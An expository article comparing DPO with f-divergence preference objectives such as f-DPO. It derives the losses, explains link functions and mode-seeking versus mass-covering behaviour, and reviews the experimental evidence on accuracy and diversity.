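# KTO and f-divergence preference objectives compared with DPO

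## Background: the DPO loss and f-divergences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way of fitting chat models to people's preferences. Researchers have since altered the DPO loss in two main ways. Some replace the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure of difference between probability distributions used in the derivation, with another member of the f-divergence family. Others remove the need for paired responses. For example, KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) uses single responses labelled good or bad. Both changes are easiest to follow from DPO's derivation.

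### Training on a fixed set of comparisons

A language model takes a text, the prompt $x$, and produces another, the response $y$. It writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the product of the token probabilities is the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ of the whole response. Researchers use the term policy, from reinforcement learning, for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The policy usually starts as a copy of a model already trained on good example answers. A second copy, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, stays frozen throughout training, and the policy should not move too far from it.

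Each data point is a triplet of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, where "w" and "l" stand for winning and losing (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Someone chose between the two responses, which is often easier than writing a good answer from scratch.

RLHF uses such comparisons to train a separate reward model, a network that scores responses. The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the scores to update the policy. This requires several models and constant sampling, and it is often unstable. DPO is offline, meaning that the dataset is collected before training and the policy generates no responses during training. It can therefore learn only from the responses in that dataset. Ideally, the reference model generated those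 responses. In practice, developers reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch.

### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

RLHF and DPO share an objective. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward, a number for how good response $y$ is. The policy should earn a high reward while staying near the reference model:

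$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Some penalty is necessary because a learned reward is accurate only near the kind of responses it was trained on, and because without one the policy may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

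This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves, by expanding the logarithm, that the objective equals $\beta\,[\log Z(x)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)]$. The policy does not affect $\log Z(x)$, and the KL term is never negative and is zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so no other policy scores as high. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore equivalent to fitting the policy to the target distribution $\pi^*$.

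As a recipe the formula is useless, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets round this with a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, a judge is equally likely to prefer either one. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95 percent chance. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe a noise model that produces these probabilities. The judge perceives each reward plus an independent random error from the Gumbel distribution and picks the response with the larger sum. The difference of two such errors follows a logistic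 distribution, so the preference probability is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the reward difference.

The DPO loss now follows in five steps.

1. Take the logarithm of the optimum: $\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$.
2. Solve for the reward: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$.
3. Subtract the reward of $y_l$ from that of $y_w$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both and drops out.
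4. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry model, which then contains only $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
5. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and maximise the probability of the choices in the dataset, which means minimising its negative logarithm.

The result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

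The fraction $\rho(y)$ is the density ratio of a response, and its logarithm is the log-ratio. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of $y_w$ minus that of $y_l$, and the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$.

At the optimum, the implicit reward equals the true reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, as Ethayarajh and colleagues note, so it includes an unknown offset that varies by prompt. This offset cancels when a loss compares two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. A loss on single responses, such as KTO, has no second reward to subtract, so it needs a separate baseline.

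The derivation stops being exact at step 5. The algebra holds for $\pi^*$, but the policy may be unable to represent $\pi^*$, or training may never reach it.

Still, DPO worked well in its first tests, which Rafailov and colleagues ran on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written reference summaries about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO at its best sampling setting. In a second task, generating film reviews with positive sentiment, the true reward could be computed, and DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model.

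### One pair in numbers

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, so the density ratios are 2 and 0.5. The log-ratios are 0.693 and −0.693. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.0693 and −0.0693, and the margin is 0.139. The Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice is $\sigma(0.139)=0.535$, and the loss is 0.626. Before training, the policy was equal to the reference model, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693.

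So a fourfold shift in relative probability moves the prediction from 50 percent to only 53.5 percent. To reach 95 percent at this beta, the two log-ratios must differ by about 29. Because the log-ratios are computed over whole responses, that difference averages roughly 0.15 per token over 200 tokens.

The loss depends only on the quotient of the density ratios. Ratios of 0.4 and 0.1 give the same margin of 0.139 and the same loss, although the policy has then made both the preferred and the rejected response less likely.

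The gradient shows how hard a pair pulls on the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

A training step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, is the pair's weight, which in the example has fallen from 0.05 at the start to 0.0465. It is 0.005 at a margin of 3 and 0.095, close to its maximum of $\beta$, at a margin of −3. The gradient therefore comes mostly from pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly, and pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate. However, a better policy gives more weight to mislabelled pairs, because it ranks them opposite to their labels.

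### f-divergences

The KL divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities, and so does every other f-divergence. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, called the generator, and average it over $q$:

$$D_f(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[f\!\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)\right].$$

The generator $f$ assigns a value to each ratio $u=p/q$, and the f-divergence is the average of these values under $q$. Because $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$, the divergence is never negative. If $f$ is also strictly convex around 1, the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Statisticians developed this family of divergences in the 1960s.

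In the table, $p$ is the policy, $q$ is the reference model, and the generators come from Wang and colleagues. The last column gives each divergence for a prompt with two possible responses. The reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, so the density ratios $p/q$ are 1.6 and 0.4.

| Divergence | Generator $f(u)$ | Derivative $f'(u)$ | Example |
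|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(policy‖reference) | $u\log u$ | $\log u+1$ | 0.193 |
| Forward KL, KL(reference‖policy) | $-\log u$ | $-1/u$ | 0.223 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$ | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | 0.101 |
| Alpha, $0<\alpha<1$ | $\frac{u^{1-\alpha}-(1-\alpha)u-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$ | $\frac{1-u^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$ | 0.205 (at $\alpha=0.5$) |
| Chi-squared | $(u-1)^2$ | $2(u-1)$ | 0.360 |
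| Total variation | $\frac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | $\frac12$ above 1, $-\frac12$ below | 0.300 |

The alpha family interpolates between the two KL divergences, approaching reverse KL as $\alpha \to 0$ and forward KL as $\alpha \to 1$. Comparing values in the last column across rows is not very informative because each generator has its own scale. For example, total variation is at most 1, and the Jensen–Shannon generator used here gives twice the usual value.

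Adding any multiple of $u-1$ to a generator $f$ leaves the divergence unchanged, since the average of $u-1$ under $q$ is zero. It shifts the derivative by a constant, which cancels when two responses are compared, just as $\log Z(x)$ did. The "+1" in the first row can therefore be ignored, which leaves DPO's logarithm. The first group of alternatives is based on replacing this logarithm with a different derivative.

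### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

The choice of divergence matters most when the policy cannot match its target exactly. Suppose a prompt has two good answers and one bad one, and the target gives each good answer probability 0.495 and the bad one 0.01. Suppose also that only two policies are available. The narrow policy gives the first good answer probability 0.98 and the other two answers 0.01 each. The broad policy gives each answer probability one third.

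| | Narrow policy | Broad policy |
|---|---|---|
| KL(policy‖target) | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| KL(target‖policy) | 1.59 | 0.36 |

Minimising KL(policy‖target) is mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. It selects the narrow policy, which almost never gives one of the two good answers. Minimising KL(target‖policy) is mass-covering. It selects the broad policy, which gives both good answers but also gives the bad one a third of the time.

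The difference comes from the individual terms of the sums, as *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, explains. In KL(target‖policy), the term for an answer that the target includes grows without limit as the policy's probability for it goes to zero, whereas in KL(policy‖target) an answer that the policy never gives contributes nothing. Pinsker's inequality holds with the arguments in either order, so a KL divergence below $\delta$ in either direction keeps every probability within $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ of its target. *TMPO* derives a diversity guarantee from this inequality but overstates the result by presenting it as something that the mode-seeking direction cannot offer. The two directions differ only while the divergence is still large.

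Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, measured how the choice of divergence changes the fit of a single Gaussian to a mixture of several. Minimising KL(data‖model) gave a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 1.83. Minimising KL(model‖data) gave a higher mean, 1.58, and a smaller standard deviation, 1.63. Jensen–Shannon fell in between, at 1.31 and 1.75.

A single bell curve is a very rigid model, though, and a language model is not. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, repeated the exercise with a flexible distribution, free to set each probability separately, and found that either direction recovered both peaks. In penalised reward training, they argue, the loss of variety mostly has another cause: the target is itself narrow. From the formula for $\pi^*$, the relative probability of two responses is

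$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

With beta at 0.001, a setting they describe as common in reinforcement learning, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers with equal probability under the reference model makes the better one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. In one of their simulations, the two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model gave the lower-reward answer a higher probability. The formula predicts that the higher-reward answer becomes the more likely one when beta falls below about 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. They also show that maximizing reward with a forward-KL penalty is not equivalent to a mass-covering fit, because its gradient is not that of KL(target‖policy) for any fixed target.

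How far the older intuition applies to language models depends on how close training comes to the optimum. Dymetman expects training to fall noticeably short, and gives a toy example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. The ideal policy keeps the base model's proportions among the valid three. One candidate policy nearly keeps those proportions and gives a valid output 93 percent of the time. Another gives a valid output 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on one output. When beta is small enough, KL(policy‖target) favours the second. Offline training on a finite set of pairs probably stops short of its optimum too, so "mode-seeking" is best read as a tendency there, and beta deserves at least as much attention as the choice of divergence.

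### Two senses of "forward" and "reverse"

The names of the two KL directions are easy to confuse. In the table above, and in most work on penalties, reverse KL is KL(policy‖reference) and forward KL is KL(reference‖policy). For other pairs of distributions, writing out the arguments is safer than relying on the names.

The clearest conflict in terminology concerns DPO itself. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose a method called EXO and say that it minimises the reverse KL, while DPO minimises the forward KL. In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call DPO "reverse" and EXO "forward". Only the labels differ. Both papers pair DPO with KL(target‖policy) and EXO with KL(policy‖target), and Han and colleagues admit in a footnote that their order is unconventional.

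A generator does not reliably identify the divergence either. Nowozin and colleagues list $-\log u$ as reverse KL, while Wang and colleagues list $u\log u$, because the trained model is in the denominator of the ratio in the first paper and in the numerator in the second. Nowozin and colleagues' table also contains a slip for chi-squared, pairing the generator $(u-1)^2$ with an integral that divides by $p$, although the definition gives division by $q$.

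Descriptions of DPO differ on whether it is mode-seeking. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) classifies it as mode-seeking because of its reverse-KL penalty. Ji and colleagues call it "mean-seeking", meaning that it spreads probability over the region between the target distribution's peaks. The two descriptions concern different parts of the method. The first refers to the KL(policy‖reference) penalty that defines the target $\pi^*$, and the second to the logistic loss, which fits the policy to that target, pair by pair, in the direction KL(target‖policy).

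DPO thus contains two divergences, and researchers have replaced each of them. Wang and colleagues change the divergence in the penalty towards the reference model. This changes the optimal policy, since each choice of $f$ has its own, as *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) stresses. Han and colleagues change the divergence used to fit the target policy. The target stays the same, so a policy flexible enough to match it still reaches the same optimum, and the choice of divergence affects only where a less flexible policy ends up. f-divergences also have two uses outside the original derivation. They can measure the separation between good and bad responses, which training then increases, and they can determine how a loss allows for unreliable data.

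## Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence

Wang and colleagues identified the f-divergences for which the DPO derivation still holds, with the derivative of the generator replacing the logarithm. They called the resulting family f-DPO. It uses the same preference pairs and the same two models as DPO.

### From the penalty to the loss

The objective keeps its shape, with a general f-divergence as the penalty:

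$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=1,\quad \pi(y\mid x)\ge 0.$$

DPO's derivation could ignore the requirement that no probability be negative, because an exponential is always positive. Here the requirement matters.

Wang and colleagues first try a solution of the same form as DPO's, with the inverse of $f'$ in place of the exponential. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta f'(Z(x)\,\rho^*(y))$, where $\rho^*$ is the density ratio of the optimal policy and $Z(x)$ is the normalising constant. If $f'$ is the logarithm, $Z(x)$ becomes a separate term that cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, as in DPO. With forward KL, $f'(u)=-1/u$, so the reward is $-\beta/(Z(x)\rho^*(y))$ and $Z(x)$ does not cancel. Estimating $Z(x)$ would take many samples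 per prompt, which DPO avoids.

This obstacle is only partly real, because the copied formula is correct just for reverse KL. For other generators, the normalising constant is an additive term inside the inverse of $f'$. We can derive its position using Lagrange multipliers, which turn constraints into extra terms of the objective.

1. Add a multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and a multiplier $\mu(x,y)\ge 0$ for each response's constraint $\pi(y\mid x)\ge 0$:
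$$\sum_y\pi\,r-\beta\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)-\lambda\Big(\sum_y\pi-1\Big)+\sum_y\mu\,\pi.$$
2. Differentiate with respect to the probability of one response and set the result to zero. The $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in front of $f$ cancels the one inside it, which leaves $r-\beta f'(\rho^*)-\lambda+\mu=0$.
3. Solve for the reward: $r(x,y)=\beta f'(\rho^*(y))+\lambda(x)-\mu(x,y)$.
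4. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term $\lambda(x)$ drops out, but $\mu(x,y)$ can differ between the responses.
5. Apply complementary slackness, the rule that $\mu(x,y)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)=0$ at the optimum. A multiplier can be positive only where the optimal probability is exactly zero. If the optimal policy gives every response some probability, however small, every $\mu$ is zero.
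6. Put the reward difference into the Bradley–Terry model and replace $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{f}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(\rho(y_w))-\beta f'(\rho(y_l))\big)\Big].$$

The derivative $f'$ is the link function: it turns a density ratio into an implicit reward.

The argument now depends on step 5. Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the reference model gives every response a positive probability, and that $f'$ is invertible and undefined at zero. For the generators that pass their test, "undefined at zero" means that the slope of $f$ falls to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero. If a policy never gives some response, moving a tiny amount of probability to it can lower the expected reward by only a finite amount per unit moved, but reduces the penalty at an unlimited rate. A small enough move therefore improves the objective,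 so an optimal policy gives every response a positive probability. Invertibility means that each value of the link corresponds to only one ratio, so the rewards determine the policy.

The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, proved that for a smooth generator whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation works if and only if that limit is minus infinity, whether or not the generator is convex. But in their own nonconvex example, $f(u)=\frac12(\log u)^2$, the link $\log u/u$ rises until $u=e$ and then falls, so two different ratios can have the same implicit reward. Once the ratio of a rejected response has passed $e$, a training step makes that response even more likely.

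### Why total variation and chi-squared fail

Take a prompt with two responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model, and let the first have the higher reward.

With a total variation penalty, moving probability $\delta$ to the better response increases the expected reward by $\delta$ times the reward gap and the penalty by $\beta\delta$. The best policy is therefore the reference model if the gap is below $\beta$, and always gives the better response if the gap is above $\beta$. Policies in between are optimal only when the gap equals $\beta$, so we can infer from the policy only whether the gap exceeds $\beta$. The link likewise takes only two values, $\frac12$ and $-\frac12$, and is flat on either side of 1, so the loss would have no gradient to train on.

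Plain chi-squared has an invertible link, $2(u-1)$, but fails for a different reason, because the link has a finite value, $-2$, at a ratio of zero. In the example, the worse response reaches probability zero when the reward gap reaches $4\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, gaps of 0.5 and 5 lead to the same policy. The multiplier $\mu$ for the worse response is then positive and accounts for the difference, so the gap can't be recovered from the policy. Adding the generator of reverse KL to that of chi-squared restores the infinite slope at zero and makes the mixed penalty usable.

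### What each link does to a pair

The table compares four links that satisfy the theorem. The last three columns give the margin, before multiplying by beta, for three pairs of density ratios. In each pair, the preferred response's ratio is four times the rejected response's.

| Penalty | Link | Gradient factor | Ratios 2 and 0.5 | Ratios 0.4 and 0.1 | Ratios 8 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | $\log u$ | $1$ | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
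| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | $1/u$ | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.375 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | $\frac{1}{1+u}$ | 0.693 | 1.145 | 0.288 |
| Alpha, at $\alpha=0.5$ | $\frac{1-u^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$ | $u^{-\alpha}$ | 1.414 | 3.162 | 0.707 |

The logarithm is the only one of the four functions for which the margin depends solely on the quotient of the ratios. With the other three, the margin is larger when both responses have become less likely than when both have become more likely, and under forward KL it is twenty times as large.

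The gradient factor comes from differentiating the link. A small change in the log-probability of a response with ratio $u$ changes $f'(u)$ by $u f''(u)$ times as much, so the gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big[g(\rho(y_w))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-g(\rho(y_l))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad g(u)=u f''(u).$$

DPO has $g=1$, so it pushes equally hard on both responses in a pair. For a response that has become ten times as likely as under the reference model, $g$ is 0.1 for forward KL, 0.09 for Jensen–Shannon and 0.32 for alpha at 0.5, so all three promote such a response much more weakly than DPO does. For a response that has become ten times less likely, the values are 10, 0.91 and 3.2. Jensen–Shannon behaves much like DPO there, while forward KL pushes ten times as hard as DPO, down if the response is the rejected one and up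 if it is the preferred one.

These factors can become very large because each ratio is computed over a whole response. A log-ratio of −10 is ordinary for a long response, and $1/u$ is then about 22,000. If the policy ranks the pair correctly, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks faster than the factor grows, and the gradient vanishes. If it ranks the pair incorrectly, the weight stays near 1 and a single pair can dominate a batch. Code for such links needs protection against overflow. Pipano and colleagues, whose link also grows steeply at low ratios, capped its exponent at 50.

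The links also have different upper limits. Under forward KL, the implicit reward starts at $-\beta$ and can rise only to zero, however likely the preferred response becomes. At a beta of 0.1, promoting that response can therefore raise the predicted preference from 50 percent to at most 52.5 percent, and any further increase has to come from demoting the rejected one. With the preferred response unchanged, cutting the rejected response's probability to a thirtieth brings the prediction to 95 percent. In DPO, the two ratios would have to differ by a factor of about six trillion to reach the same prediction. So at equal beta, training with forward KL much sooner reaches the point where changing the policy further barely lowers the loss.

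The ideal policies also differ. For forward KL, step 3 gives $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)/(\lambda(x)-r(x,y))$, which *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also derives. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, a reward gap of 1 and beta at 0.1, the worse response has a probability of 0.0045 percent under reverse KL, 4.8 percent under forward KL, 1.5 percent under alpha at 0.5, and 0.0015 percent under Jensen–Shannon.

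Forward KL therefore delays concentration on the best strategy but doesn't prevent it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that this strategy gets at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability once the reward gap divided by $\beta$ reaches $(1-\nu)/\varepsilon$, where $\nu$ is the strategy's probability under the reference model. As $\beta$ falls, the probability left for the alternatives shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$ under forward KL, but exponentially in $1/\beta$ under reverse KL.

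### The 2023 experiments

Wang and colleagues first compared f-DPO with PPO on film reviews from the IMDB dataset, using GPT-2-large as the base model and the sentiment classifier SiEBERT to supply the reward. They ran f-DPO with beta at 0.1 and PPO with four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.3. At a given divergence from the reference model, f-DPO earned more reward, even though PPO trained on the true reward. PPO could not learn stable estimates of future reward when the reward included a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. These penalties vary over a much wider range than the reverse KL penalty. Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss helped.

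Among the f-DPO policies, reverse KL gave the lowest entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are. Forward KL gave the highest, and Jensen–Shannon fell in between.

The second experiment used Pythia 2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and Anthropic HH, a dataset of dialogues in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Accuracy is presumably the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward ranks as the annotators did, so guessing would score 50 percent. To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 25 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1.0. Self-BLEU measures how much these responses overlap, and distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

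| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Alpha 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| Alpha 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Alpha 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Replacing reverse KL with forward KL lowers accuracy by 13 points and improves every measure of diversity. f-DPO is best known for this tradeoff.

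The smaller differences in accuracy are less reliable. All six accuracies are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on only 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL beat Jensen–Shannon by one pair, and the odd order of alpha 0.3 and 0.5 reflects a difference of five pairs. The gap between the two KL directions is about three standard errors and is probably real. But with so few pairs, forward KL's accuracy of 54.30 percent is hardly distinguishable from guessing. That makes its diversity less impressive, because a policy that has learned little from the preferences will keep most of the variety it started with.

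A model can also rank pairs well without writing good answers. When GPT-4 judged the models' answers to the open-ended questions in MT-Bench, Jensen–Shannon beat both reverse KL and alpha, and alpha did slightly better than forward KL.

Anyone who only wants more varied output can raise the sampling temperature, which is simpler than changing the divergence and had a larger effect. For the reverse KL model, distinct-2 was 0.06 at a temperature of 0.6, 0.15 at 1.0 and 0.66 at 1.4. Switching from reverse to forward KL at a temperature of 1.0 raised it only from 0.15 to 0.21. The comparison is incomplete, because Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the higher temperature reduces quality.

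### The calibration bound

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two. Wang and colleagues prove that when two policies are close in f-divergence, the ECE of one cannot exceed that of the other by much. For KL and Jensen–Shannon the bounds are

$$\mathrm{ECE}(\theta_1)-\mathrm{ECE}(\theta_2)\le \mathbb{E}_x\Big[2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_1}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_2})}\Big],\qquad \mathrm{ECE}(\theta_1)-\mathrm{ECE}(\theta_2)\le\mathbb{E}_x\Big[4\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JS}(\pi_{\theta_1},\pi_{\theta_2})}\Big].$$

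If the reference model $\theta_2$ is well calibrated, fine-tuning that stays near it cannot make calibration much worse. The calibration error can change by at most four times the total variation distance between the two models, which Pinsker's inequality bounds in terms of the KL divergence.

In practice the bound is too loose to help choose a penalty. ECE never exceeds 1, so the KL version gives no information once the divergence reaches 0.125, and the Jensen–Shannon version gives none once it reaches about 0.031. Spread over a 200-token response, a KL divergence of 0.125 is less than 0.001 per token, and preference training normally moves a policy much further than that. The accompanying experiment, again with Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH, is more informative. Calibration error grew during training, but it grew less with a higher beta (the values tested were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9).

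### Does the trade between accuracy and diversity hold?

These results are all from 2023, on models that are very small by current standards. The closest thing to a replication is in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, which also used Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic HH, with the same beta and learning rate for every loss. It used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses with the ones annotators had preferred.

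| Model | Win rate (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5 | 3.508 |
| Forward KL | 34.5 | 3.354 |
| Alpha 0.1 | 47.5 | 3.125 |
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 48.5 | 2.801 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 52.0 | 2.723 |
| Mixed chi-squared | 53.5 | 2.369 |

The trade-off between win rate and diversity reappears, but DPO is no longer at one end of it, since Jensen–Shannon and mixed chi-squared won more often and had lower entropy. The starting model also fits the trade-off. Forward KL kept its diversity but won only one percentage point more often than this model, which had no preference training. Much of the apparent effect of the divergence's shape may therefore be an effect of distance, because at a shared beta some penalties let the policy move further from the reference model than others. For example, Jensen–Shannon's generator has half the curvature of the KL generators at a ratio of 1, so it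 penalises small movements away from the reference model half as strongly, and its result resembles what one might expect from DPO with a lower beta. A fair comparison would tune beta separately for each penalty and then compare diversity at equal win rates.

The smaller gaps in win rate are again uncertain. The win rates are all multiples of half a percent, which suggests 200 comparisons and a standard error of about 3.5 points. The other diversity measures also don't always match entropy. Jensen–Shannon and mixed chi-squared were slightly more diverse than DPO by self-BLEU. On a second task, summarising Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, only mixed chi-squared was tested from the f-DPO family. It did no better than DPO, with a win rate of 46 percent against 47 and slightly lower entropy.

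The same experiments show that a higher win rate need not come with lower entropy. The paper kept the links but replaced the logistic function around the margin with another loss, which weights the pairs differently. With DPO's own link, the win rate rose from 48.5 to 57.0 percent and entropy from 2.801 to 3.010. With the Jensen–Shannon link, the win rate rose to 55.0 percent and entropy to 2.856. With forward KL, the win rate rose by five percentage points, but entropy fell slightly.

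Pipano and colleagues tested their non-convex link, under the name SquaredPO, on the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They were addressing a different weakness of DPO, its tendency to make the preferred response less likely along with the rejected one. After four passes over a dataset of Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate against the starting model had dropped from 51.8 to 34.7 percent, while SquaredPO's stayed between 50.6 and 51.0. Among preferred responses whose probability fell in the first pass, the probability kept falling in every later pass for 99.6 percent under DPO and 4.2 percent under SquaredPO. After a single pass, the two methods scored nearly the same on general benchmarks. However, a 51 percent win rate against the starting model is a small gain, and SquaredPO may be stable partly because it changes the model less.

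The position of the generator's minimum cannot explain the falling probabilities, although the theory behind SquaredPO ties them to it. The minimum is at $1/e$ for $u\log u$ and at 1 for SquaredPO, but $u\log u-(u-1)$ also has its minimum at 1 and still gives DPO exactly, since adding a multiple of $u-1$ to the generator doesn't change the loss. The steepness of the link at low ratios is a likelier cause. With beta at 0.01, as in these runs, SquaredPO reaches a predicted preference probability of 95 percent when the rejected response has fallen to about a seventieth of its reference probability. DPO needs a log-ratio difference of 294 to reach the same prediction, so training keeps widening the gap between the two log-ratios.

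Most of the newer evidence comes from online reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the policy generates answers and a program checks them. This evidence bears on f-DPO only indirectly, because the divergence is an explicit penalty there and no link is involved. Accuracy is measured by Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and diversity is reflected in Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties both gave higher Pass@1 and Pass@k than GRPO, a standard algorithm for such training. Accuracy and diversity did not trade off, largely because of how the penalty was applied. It covered only problems that the model already solved almost every time,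 and used answers stored before training to preserve that ability. Hard problems carried no penalty, which left the model free to explore new answers to them.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Reverse KL worked better for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for that kind of reasoning. The two results do not directly contradict each other, since this method uses the KL term to assign credit to tokens, but they make it hard to recommend either direction in general.

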